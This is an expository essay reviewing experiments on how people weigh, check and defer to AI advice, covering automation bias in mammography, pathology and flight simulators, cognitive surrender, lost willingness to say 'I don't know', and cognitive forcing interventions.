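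In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used the judge–advisor experiment. Participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, or forecast how popular a song would be, and then saw advice that supposedly came from an algorithm or from other people. They relied more on the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm.

Differences in study design help reconcile the two results. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the model err and faced an all-or-nothing choice about using it, while Logg and colleagues' mostly received no feedback and could move part of the way towards the advice. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate rather than another person's, and that national security professionals discounted the algorithm's advice more than lay people did, which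 made them less accurate. Doctors deciding whether to override an AI are experts weighing its advice against their own judgement, so these results suggest that they would rely on it too little, as in the kidney trial.

Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 163 studies in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* and proposed that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and don't think the task calls for attention to an individual's particular circumstances. Otherwise they favour the human. Many people are therefore happy to let AI look for fraud in a mass of transactions but would rather have a human therapist, even if they think the AI is competent.

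The rule fits the two older papers fairly well. Watching a model make mistakes lowers its perceived capability, and guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph requires no personal attention. Perceived capability can also rise. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) describes a study in which people felt more positive about an AI's ethical advice after seeing how good it could be. The rule is limited because it concerns what people believe about the AI, which doesn't establish whether its advice should be followed. The evidence is also limited, because many studies of aversion measure which advisor people like rather than which one they rely on. A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* similarly distinguishes bystanders who only evaluate advice from people who have to decide whether to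 follow it.

### Preferring one advisor and following another

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, ran three experiments with more than 1,250 people to measure which source of advice people prefer and how much they rely on the advice they get. Antipov (2026) describes the results in *Ненавидите нейросети?*, a Russian news report from November 2026. Participants first said whether they would rather have financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then made a provisional investment, with real money depending on the outcome. After receiving a recommendation from a human or an AI, assigned at random, they could change the amount.

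In all three experiments, people moved about as far towards the AI's advice as towards the human's. One experiment also measured trust. Participants who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human advisor, but the AI's advice influenced them no less.

The conference poster *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) describes what appear to be the first two experiments, with 138 and 578 people. The average weight of advice was 0.43, close to the 0.39 in the older literature. Participants preferred humans only slightly, with an average of 57 in the first experiment on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). Those with strong preferences gave more weight to the advisor they preferred.

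That weakens the study's most striking interpretation, that people who dislike AI are as open to its influence as anyone else. It is safer to conclude that a mild preference for human advice has little effect on how people use AI advice once they have it. Preferences could also matter in a way that random assignment rules out, because outside the laboratory people choose whom to ask, and someone who avoids AI may never see its advice. The psychologists did not test whether the advice was any good, so the results can't show whether giving both advisors equal weight was a mistake.

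People can also rate AI advisors more highly than human ones without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but also as more sycophantic. The chatbots gave more facts and justified their recommendations more often, but donations did not differ across the three groups.

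A chatbot sometimes influences people's choices more than a human advisor does. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked participants to choose between two fictional index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund reduced that share by almost 30 points. Human advisors who were paid to persuade had significantly less effect. Some participants dealt with a "bank AI" and learned that the bank could profit from their choice, but the University of Bayreuth (2026) reports that this did not measurably reduce the chatbot's influence.

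The kind of decision may explain part of the difference. Many people are unsure how to compare two funds, and a fluent argument can persuade them. How much to give to charity depends more on values they already hold. The form of the advice may matter too. Musso and Kappes's participants received a recommendation, while Greubel and colleagues' chatbot could also argue for its recommendation. This explanation would fit the idea that people discount advice because they can't see the reasons for it, although the donation experiment shows that giving reasons is not always enough to persuade them. No experiment has varied the source, the argument and the type of decision together, so these explanations remain guesses.

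Human involvement can also change how people respond to AI advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study conducted with a large European savings bank, compared investment advice from an AI alone with advice that a banker and an AI produced together. HEC Paris, where two of the researchers work, reports that the banker's presence made customers more comfortable with their decisions, and that this may lead to better investment results. The bankers did not necessarily make the advice worse. If the advice is about equally good either way, involving a person can be useful because customers are more willing to act on it.

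### Answering before or after seeing the advice

In judge–advisor experiments, participants give an answer before they see the advice, but most software doesn't require this. Chatbot users often have no estimate of their own when the reply arrives, and any estimate they then form may start from the AI's answer. Psychologists call this anchoring, and researchers have studied it in pathologists.

Anchoring makes people give the AI more weight than they realise. Suppose someone sees the AI's number before making their own estimate, and this pulls their estimate 40% of the way from what they would have said alone towards the AI's number. They then deliberately move 40% of the remaining distance. They believe they have given the AI a weight of 0.4, but the true weight is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.64. They also see only 60% of the original disagreement, so the AI seems to confirm their view more than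 it does.

Giving the AI more weight can help. With *h* = 10, *a* = 8 and independent errors, a weight of 0.64 happens to be close to the ideal 0.61, so anchoring would correct the usual underweighting. It does harm when the person would otherwise have noticed something the AI missed. For example, the baker who starts from 200 loaves may never think of the festival.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice protects that knowledge and keeps the person's errors more independent of the AI's, which averaging depends on. It also makes disagreement visible, which can prompt the person to reconsider. But people may defend an answer once they have given it. The clinicians in the kidney trial answered first, and their reluctance to switch seems to reflect commitment to their answers, but this can't be confirmed because no group in the trial saw the AI's suggestion first.

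Everett and colleagues varied whether the AI or the doctor gave an assessment first. Scores were 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the doctor did. The difference is small, but it does not support a rule that doctors should always answer first.

Whether people should answer before or after seeing the AI's advice should depend on the mistakes they would otherwise make. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no questions, only the AI was right in 15 and only the human in 10. Suppose that answering first makes people 20 percentage points less likely to switch, whether or not the AI is right. They would then get 3 fewer of the 15 right and 2 more of the 10, so the joint score would fall by 1. If the human were right in the 15 and the AI in the 10, the score would rise by 1. Answering first is therefore more useful where people know things that the AI doesn't than where the AI is simply better.

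## How AI changes what people look at and check

Like the baker who starts from the software's forecast, a radiologist who starts from the software's marks may overlook something that the software missed. The AI has then affected the decision by changing what the person pays attention to, before they weigh any advice.

### Marked and unmarked areas

Software for reading mammograms typically scores regions of the image by how suspicious they look and marks those that score above a threshold. A mark gives the radiologist a reason to look at that region. The radiologist can also easily assume that unmarked regions are safe, even though the software leaves a region unmarked whether it scored zero or just below the threshold.

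Researchers can use eye-tracking cameras to follow how AI advice shifts people's attention. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately.

That trade-off is worthwhile when the software marks the right places. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied what happens when it doesn't. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on 14 of the 20 cases without cancer.

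On the cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eyes also settled on points in these images slightly less often with AI (0.44 times per second against 0.47). That 6% drop seems too small to explain the loss of almost half the detections. Perhaps readers often looked at the cancer but dismissed it, partly because the software hadn't marked it.

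False marks did not mislead these readers in the same way. On the cancer-free cases that the AI had marked, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. In one such case, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone, but only two did with the AI, although it had marked three places. The AI had scored those places only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers. The order of the readings could also explain the result, because everyone used the AI in the second round. If readers had become less inclined to call anything suspicious by then, they would have both missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms.

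AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers advise developers to choose thresholds that minimize misses, since readers can dismiss false marks. They add that developers should do this without increasing the number of marks, because marks take time to deal with. Median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. But lowering a given program's threshold to catch more cancers will usually produce more marks.

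### Omission and commission errors

The cancers that readers missed along with the AI are omission errors, while following a wrong prompt is a commission error. In the 1990s, Skitka and colleagues measured both in a simplified flight simulator. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges for events that required them to press a button. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the instruments were always accurate.

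The table gives the average number of correct responses. (The 6.0 is worked out from the other figures.)

| What the aid did | Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no warning | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one of them resisted all six, and almost a quarter followed all six. Yet on average they thought that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%.

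The aid still helped overall, because it led to 11 more correct responses on the 88 routine events and about 6 fewer on the other 12. If the students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped being useful once it failed on about 20% of events.

A second experiment, with 144 students, tested ways to reduce both kinds of error. Adding a second crew member, displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction, and training students that they must verify made no difference to either kind. Students whose training explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. People can check an instruction when it appears, but they can catch an event the aid misses only by watching all the time.

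Professional pilots made commission errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The researchers had reminded them that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

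### Radiologists and pathologists

In the best-known medical experiment of this kind, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. They used BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram is. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

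| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience hardly mattered when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. The gap in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions may overstate the harm from wrong ones, because correct suggestions may have improved accuracy. The researchers had no readings made without suggestions that could separate the two effects.

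*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's blood vessels, with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each group gave only 30 ratings in each condition, so the result for the very experienced readers is encouraging but tentative.

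Experience may protect people better against false alarms than against misses. The experienced readers in Taib and colleagues' study coped well with false marks but badly with missing ones. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reports that in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated the danger, but omission errors were similar across all three experience groups. A radiologist can examine a marked spot and recognise it as harmless, but has no particular spot to examine when nothing is marked.

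Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Some genetic tests are unreliable if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images without AI and, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, a 10-second countdown put the experts under time pressure for half of the images.

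An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one such test. Experts who had been right alone ended up wrong after wrong advice in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%). In another 29, experts who had been wrong alone ended up right after correct advice. The 7% is a share of all estimates made with AI, so wrong advice must have overturned a higher share of the first judgements that were correct.

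By this measure, following the AI across the threshold did slightly more harm than good. Yet the average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points without AI to 12.0 with it, because small improvements on many images can lower the average without crossing the threshold. The experiment had no group that judged the images twice without AI. Experts don't give the same estimate every time, so some of the 38 errors and some of the 29 corrections would probably have happened anyway.

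Time pressure did not make these overturned judgements more frequent, as there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without. Their average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without, but with so few cases and such varied errors, this difference could easily be chance. There is better evidence that experts relied more on the AI when hurried. On a scale much like the weight of advice, their reliance averaged 0.54 under time pressure and 0.48 without it.

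### Why people check a better AI less

Human factors researchers call it complacency when people monitor an automated system too little because it usually works. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave an influential account of it in 2010. As Romeo and Conti summarise that account, complacency and automation bias overlap and come from the same processes of attention and decision-making. Because attention is limited, a busy person gives less of it to whatever seems to be running well.

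A more accurate AI makes it more tempting to skip checks, because checking takes just as long but catches fewer errors. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 cases, checking each answer takes 2 minutes, and checking catches 80% of the AI's errors. Checking every answer takes 2,000 minutes, however accurate the AI is.

| AI's accuracy | Errors | Errors caught | Errors left | Minutes per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
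| 80% | 200 | 160 | 40 | 12.5 |
| 98% | 20 | 16 | 4 | 125 |

In general:

minutes per error caught = minutes per check ÷ (AI's error rate × share of errors caught)

If an uncaught error takes an hour to fix, checking saves time with the 80% AI but not with the 98% AI. If an error could kill a patient, both are worth checking. But the benefit of checking is much less noticeable with the 98% AI, because someone who checks 20 cases a day catches about three errors a day with the 80% AI and about one every three days with the 98% AI. If they also become less attentive and catch only 40% of the 98% AI's errors, the checking time per error caught doubles to 250 minutes.

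Staff can check less and still end up with fewer errors. In 1,000 cases, the 98% accurate AI with no checking leaves 20 errors, while the 80% accurate AI with full checking leaves 40. But giving up checking becomes dangerous if the better AI's accuracy drops. If it fell to 80% after a hospital bought a new scanner, staff who had stopped checking would let through 200 errors in 1,000 cases, five times as many as staff who had only ever used the 80% accurate AI and still checked everything.

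Researchers call a closely related pattern the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. It depends on the degree of automation, which is how much of the work the system takes over, rather than how often the system is right. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2013) pooled 18 studies. With more automation, people performed better and had less to do as long as the system worked. When it failed, they performed worse and had poorer situation awareness. Someone who hasn't been following events has to work out what is going on before they can take over. Lisanne Bainbridge had described this irony in the 1980s.

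Few of those studies involved professional operators doing realistic work. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) looked for the effect among expert operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator and didn't find it. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, replied that the experiment was not a proper test. So the effect is better established for simplified laboratory tasks than for control rooms, where training and routines may keep operators involved.

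### Other causes

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments on automation bias, published between 2015 and April 2025, with almost 20,000 participants. Professional expertise was the most consistent protection against it. In a study of 210 nurses and doctors assessing wounds, those trained in wound care were less likely to agree with wrong advice. Knowledge of AI had a less straightforward effect. In an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, people who knew very little about AI tended to avoid its advice, people with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and people with extensive knowledge relied on it in the most balanced way.

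People who saw an AI's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated the AI. Heavy workloads and short deadlines generally increased reliance, though less in tasks that called for logical reasoning. The review also describes a hiring study by Kupfer and colleagues, in which people checked an AI's recommendations more thoroughly if they had heard that it could make mistakes. Emphasising their responsibility for the decision did not have this effect. Dashboards that condensed the data reduced checking but did not make decisions worse.

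Three of the studies found no general automation bias. In one of them, on whether to end teachers' contracts, people followed an algorithm's advice mainly when it matched their stereotypes. The review selected studies that dealt with automation bias or overreliance, so it is more useful for identifying possible causes of the bias than for estimating how common it is.

### Sensible trust or bias

Following a reliable aid without checking can be rational. Hardly anyone redoes a calculator's sums. With the AI that is right 98% of the time and errors that take an hour to fix, checking everything wastes time. But if a person doesn't check and lets an error through, most experiments would count it as overreliance. Romeo and Conti found that agreement with wrong recommendations is the most common measure of automation bias. This measure cannot distinguish carelessness from a reasonable decision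 not to check.

Dratsch and colleagues' results are open to this objection. Suppose a radiologist starts with no idea how accurate the AI is, treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and then recognises that its first 10 suggestions are correct. The chance that the next one is correct is 11 in 12, or 92%. A radiologist who is right about 80% of the time without AI has good reason to defer to it when unsure. The researchers then made 30% of the suggestions wrong, so following them looks like bias. Following them is harder to defend later in the set, when an attentive radiologist would have noticed that many suggestions didn't fit the images.

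The lack of a mark can be good evidence too. Suppose a faint shadow has a 20% chance of being cancer, and the software marks 90% of cancers and 10% of harmless shadows. If it leaves this shadow unmarked, the chance of cancer falls to about 3%, and a radiologist who dismisses it will usually be right. Taib and colleagues' set of cases had an unusually high share of cancers that the AI missed, so it overrepresented the cases where this reasoning fails. The Swedish trial, in which AI support improved screening, had an ordinary mix of cases.

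The flight experiments are harder to explain as a deliberate choice to trust the aid. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't, and checking a gauge takes little time. They could have been saving their attention for the joystick task, but they did no better at it than students without the aid. They may have wanted to make less effort, since they were flying for course credit and mistakes put no one in danger. The professional pilots broke a rule that they endorsed afterwards, which is hard to describe as a deliberate policy.

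Researchers could get better evidence by telling participants how often the AI is right, then varying its accuracy, the time a check takes and the seriousness of an error. People who trust the AI sensibly should check more when errors are frequent or serious, and less when checking is slow. If a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error wastes an hour, they should start checking when the AI is wrong in more than about 4% of cases. People who still don't check when it is wrong in 15% of cases are trusting it too much.

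Another test is to have two equally reliable sources disagree, label one as automated, and swap the labels for half the participants. If people favour whichever source has the automated label, a difference in the sources' actual reliability can't be the reason.

Both tests need a record of what people looked at, such as eye movements or clicks, because people's own accounts may be wrong. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues asked airline pilots how they had reached their decisions in a simulator, the pilots often remembered seeing cues they would have expected but that had not been there.

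## How AI changes effort, confidence and willingness to say "I don't know"

A radiologist whose software marks suspicious areas still has to read the scan, but someone using a chatbot can give it the whole problem and may then do little of the thinking.

In cognitive offloading, a person hands a defined part of a task to a tool, such as a sum to a calculator. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, contrast this with cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts the AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny. A home buyer who asks a chatbot for the monthly payments on two mortgages and then compares them is offloading, while one who asks which mortgage to take and signs for it without considering why has surrendered. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible when the AI is better at the task.

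Offloading work to an AI can save effort without saving time. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 836 people short tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medallists, to do alone or with GPT-4o. The two groups took about the same time overall, although AI saved an average of 26 seconds on the harder tasks. People with AI rated the work as less effortful, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Another 401 people only predicted how long the tasks would take. Their predictions for working alone were accurate on average, but they underestimated the time with AI by almost a minute. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate the time saved because the work feels easier.

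### A chatbot that is secretly right or wrong

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 people, including a small online replication. Participants tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI could open a chatbot beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short rationale each time.

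In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of them. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 14. (The loss is given as 15 points in the paper's abstract.) They opened the chatbot for just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

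The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The 14-point loss is a better measure, but it averages over all the puzzles, including the 47% for which people never opened the chatbot. If having the option made no difference on those puzzles, the loss on the others was 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points. So people followed about 80 of every 100 wrong replies they saw, and about 27 of the 100 led them to miss a puzzle they would otherwise have solved.

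Participants with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it. Those who happened to get more wrong replies were not detectably less confident.

In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. It did not make people noticeably more likely to open the chatbot or to follow its wrong replies. Under time pressure, participants who used the chatbot at least twice had an accuracy of 71% when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong. A chatbot can therefore compensate for a lack of time when it is right, but people in a hurry have trouble correcting its mistakes.

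In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong replies they saw, while the other participants rejected 20%. The table shows how many puzzles each group solved.

| Condition | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
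| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback improved every score, but they did not reduce the harm from wrong chatbot advice. Compared with having no chatbot, wrong advice lowered scores by 12 points without payment and feedback, and by 19 points with them. Each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, so the difference between these losses could be chance. The experiment cannot separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, which also gave people a chance to notice that the chatbot was often wrong.

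People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong replies. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, were more likely to correct them.

Across the experiments, people followed 73.2% of the wrong replies they saw, and Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender. They count the 19.7% in which people rejected the reply and answered correctly as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the reply but still got the puzzle wrong. Shaw and Nave infer how people thought from the answers they gave, so someone who scrutinised the chatbot's rationale and found it convincing would still count as having surrendered. The experiments show that wrong replies lead people to give wrong answers, but they are weaker evidence that people had stopped thinking.

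### Saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave measured whether people's answers were right, but not whether people would have preferred not to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied that choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline any question. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

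In the first four experiments (1a to 3), participants could choose whether to ask the AI. In experiment 4, its answer appeared automatically. Some participants in the last three experiments gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, while declining to answer cost nothing. The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI | With AI | No AI, money at stake | With AI, money at stake |
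|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when people had AI. Only experiment 2 asked about confidence, which rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. (Having to rate their confidence may have encouraged people to guess, which could be why fewer of them declined in that experiment.)

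The AI's advice replaced some correct answers as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge. In experiment 4, without money at stake, people who saw no advice declined 35% of the questions, answered 27% correctly and got 38% wrong, while people who saw the AI's advice declined 1%, answered 7% correctly and got 92% wrong. Of the 54-point rise in wrong answers, 34 points came from people declining less often and 20 from fewer correct answers.

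A person facing a hard question has to find their best answer and then decide whether it is good enough to give. Psychologists describe this decision as a threshold. Someone whose threshold is 40 on a confidence scale will give an answer they rate at 50 but decline to answer if their best guess rates only 30.

AI advice could stop people declining to answer by raising their confidence from 30 to 75, so that they meet their usual threshold for answering. Or it could lower that threshold, perhaps because a fluent answer makes it feel unnecessary to hold back. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that the threshold falls. That is plausible, but confidence rose so much in experiment 2 that people could have declined less often without lowering their threshold. Researchers could test this by checking whether people with AI advice decline less often than equally confident people without it.

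Whichever explanation is right, AI advice changes whether people answer as well as what they answer. This matters because people who say "I don't know" often go on to get more information or help. A doctor who admits to not knowing the diagnosis orders a test or calls a specialist, while one who has an answer may go straight to treatment.

Putting money at stake had a modest effect. In experiments 3 and 4, it raised the share of questions that people with AI declined to answer by about 6 percentage points, though they still declined far less often than people without AI. In all three experiments with money at stake, it also raised the share of correct answers among people with AI by 5 to 7 points. When they could choose whether to consult the AI, money made them do so somewhat less often. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected AI to weaken the effect of money on declining, but they detected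 no such weakening.

With these payments, answering is worthwhile on average only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The rates in experiment 3 imply that people playing for money lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants, like the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, didn't know how often it would be wrong. Someone who believed the AI was right 75% of the time had good reason to answer. Their mistake would have been a poor mental model of the AI, rather than a failure to think about uncertainty.

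### Why confidence sometimes falls

In August 2026, Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School published an experiment with 440 people in which confidence fell after AI advice, especially among people who rejected the advice. After a short conversation with another player, participants decided how much money to give that player, predicted how much the player had given them, and rated their confidence. The researchers then showed them an estimate that supposedly came from an AI, but that the researchers had set above or below the participant's own prediction, and participants made a final prediction (Salvador, 2026, *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*).

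The experiment had no group without advice, so part of the fall in confidence may have come from being asked twice. The result probably doesn't contradict the studies in which confidence rose, because the advice arrived in different circumstances.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and its errors are independent of the person's. Someone with no idea of the answer is 50% sure of a guess, and becomes 80% sure by taking the AI's answer. Someone who is already 70% sure of their own answer should become 90% sure if the AI agrees. If it disagrees, their own answer has a 37% chance of being right and the AI's has a 63% chance. They should therefore be less sure than they were at the start even if they switch to the AI's answer, and less sure still if they keep their own.

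Soleimanof and Neufeld's participants had all committed to a prediction before they saw advice that contradicted it. In the film quiz, people without AI had an average confidence of only about 30, so the AI mostly supplied answers people were unsure of.

Confidence can also rise when people already know something about the task. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. In an experiment with 300 people, those randomly assigned to receive AI advice became more confident in themselves and in the AI. The researchers had removed a key step from each of the AI's plans. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check the advice thoroughly enough to notice the missing step. A missing step doesn't contradict anything the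 reader has written, so it gives them no reason to doubt the plan.

Higher confidence can therefore be justified, but it becomes a problem when it no longer helps people tell good answers from bad ones. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle, and the average rating was about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. The ratings were still somewhat informative, since a rating 10 points higher went with 22% higher odds of a correct answer.

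Soleimanof and Neufeld's results suggest that this information is valuable because people who know when they are likely to be wrong can take advice selectively. They need to do this to perform better than either they or the AI would alone. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. Confidence made less difference among participants whose confidence and accuracy were poorly matched.

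### What rigged advice can show

The experiments with deliberately wrong advice show how people respond to an AI's errors, but not how often ordinary use harms them. That also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, a right chatbot added 25.2 points to accuracy and a wrong one subtracted 14.3. If the chatbot is right in a share *q* of cases, the average change in accuracy is

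25.2*q* − 14.3(1 − *q*)

This is positive when *q* is above 36%. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, the share of puzzles people solved would be about 23 percentage points higher than if they worked alone. The formula assumes that people would treat each reply as they did in the experiment, where about half the replies were wrong. They might check a more reliable chatbot's replies less.

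Newer models also make fewer of these mistakes. Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on their film questions. All three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they often got the others right. No one has yet tested whether people decline to answer as rarely when the advice is usually correct. If they do, that would mostly be good, because most of their extra answers would be right.

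Average accuracy also hides rare but serious errors, and single-session experiments can't show whether people lose skill over months of using AI.

### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step in a procedure or interface that makes people stop and think before accepting an answer. Checklists in aviation and diagnostic "time-outs" in medicine are older examples. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested three versions for AI advice. Participants had to either click to see the AI's suggestion, decide before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

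Participants looked at a picture of a meal and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. The table shows how often participants found the right ingredient.

| Condition | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
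| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, with no significant difference between its three versions. On meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI.

Forcing produced no significant gain across all the meals. For the three quarters of meals where the AI was right, the table implies that people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw the suggestion at once, and about 67% of the time with forcing. So forcing seems to have made people somewhat less willing to follow good advice too, although a difference this small could be due to chance.

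If these figures are right, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the AI is right. Forcing would then improve average accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases (5 ÷ 24). With a more accurate AI, it would be worthwhile only if following a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one.

People also found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that goes by users' ratings might remove the features that protect users from the AI's mistakes. The paper warns that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy thinking hard, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both these people and other participants find the right ingredient, but only those who enjoy thinking hard clearly got better at choosing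 the best replacement.

*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) found that people did better on brain teasers when they tried them alone before they could consult ChatGPT. The experiment gave 130 people the bat-and-ball puzzle and one other brain teaser. People without AI scored 33%, those who could consult ChatGPT from the start scored 49%, and those who could consult it only after trying alone scored 67%, up from 38% on their first try. This last group also used twice as many prompts as those who had ChatGPT from the start.

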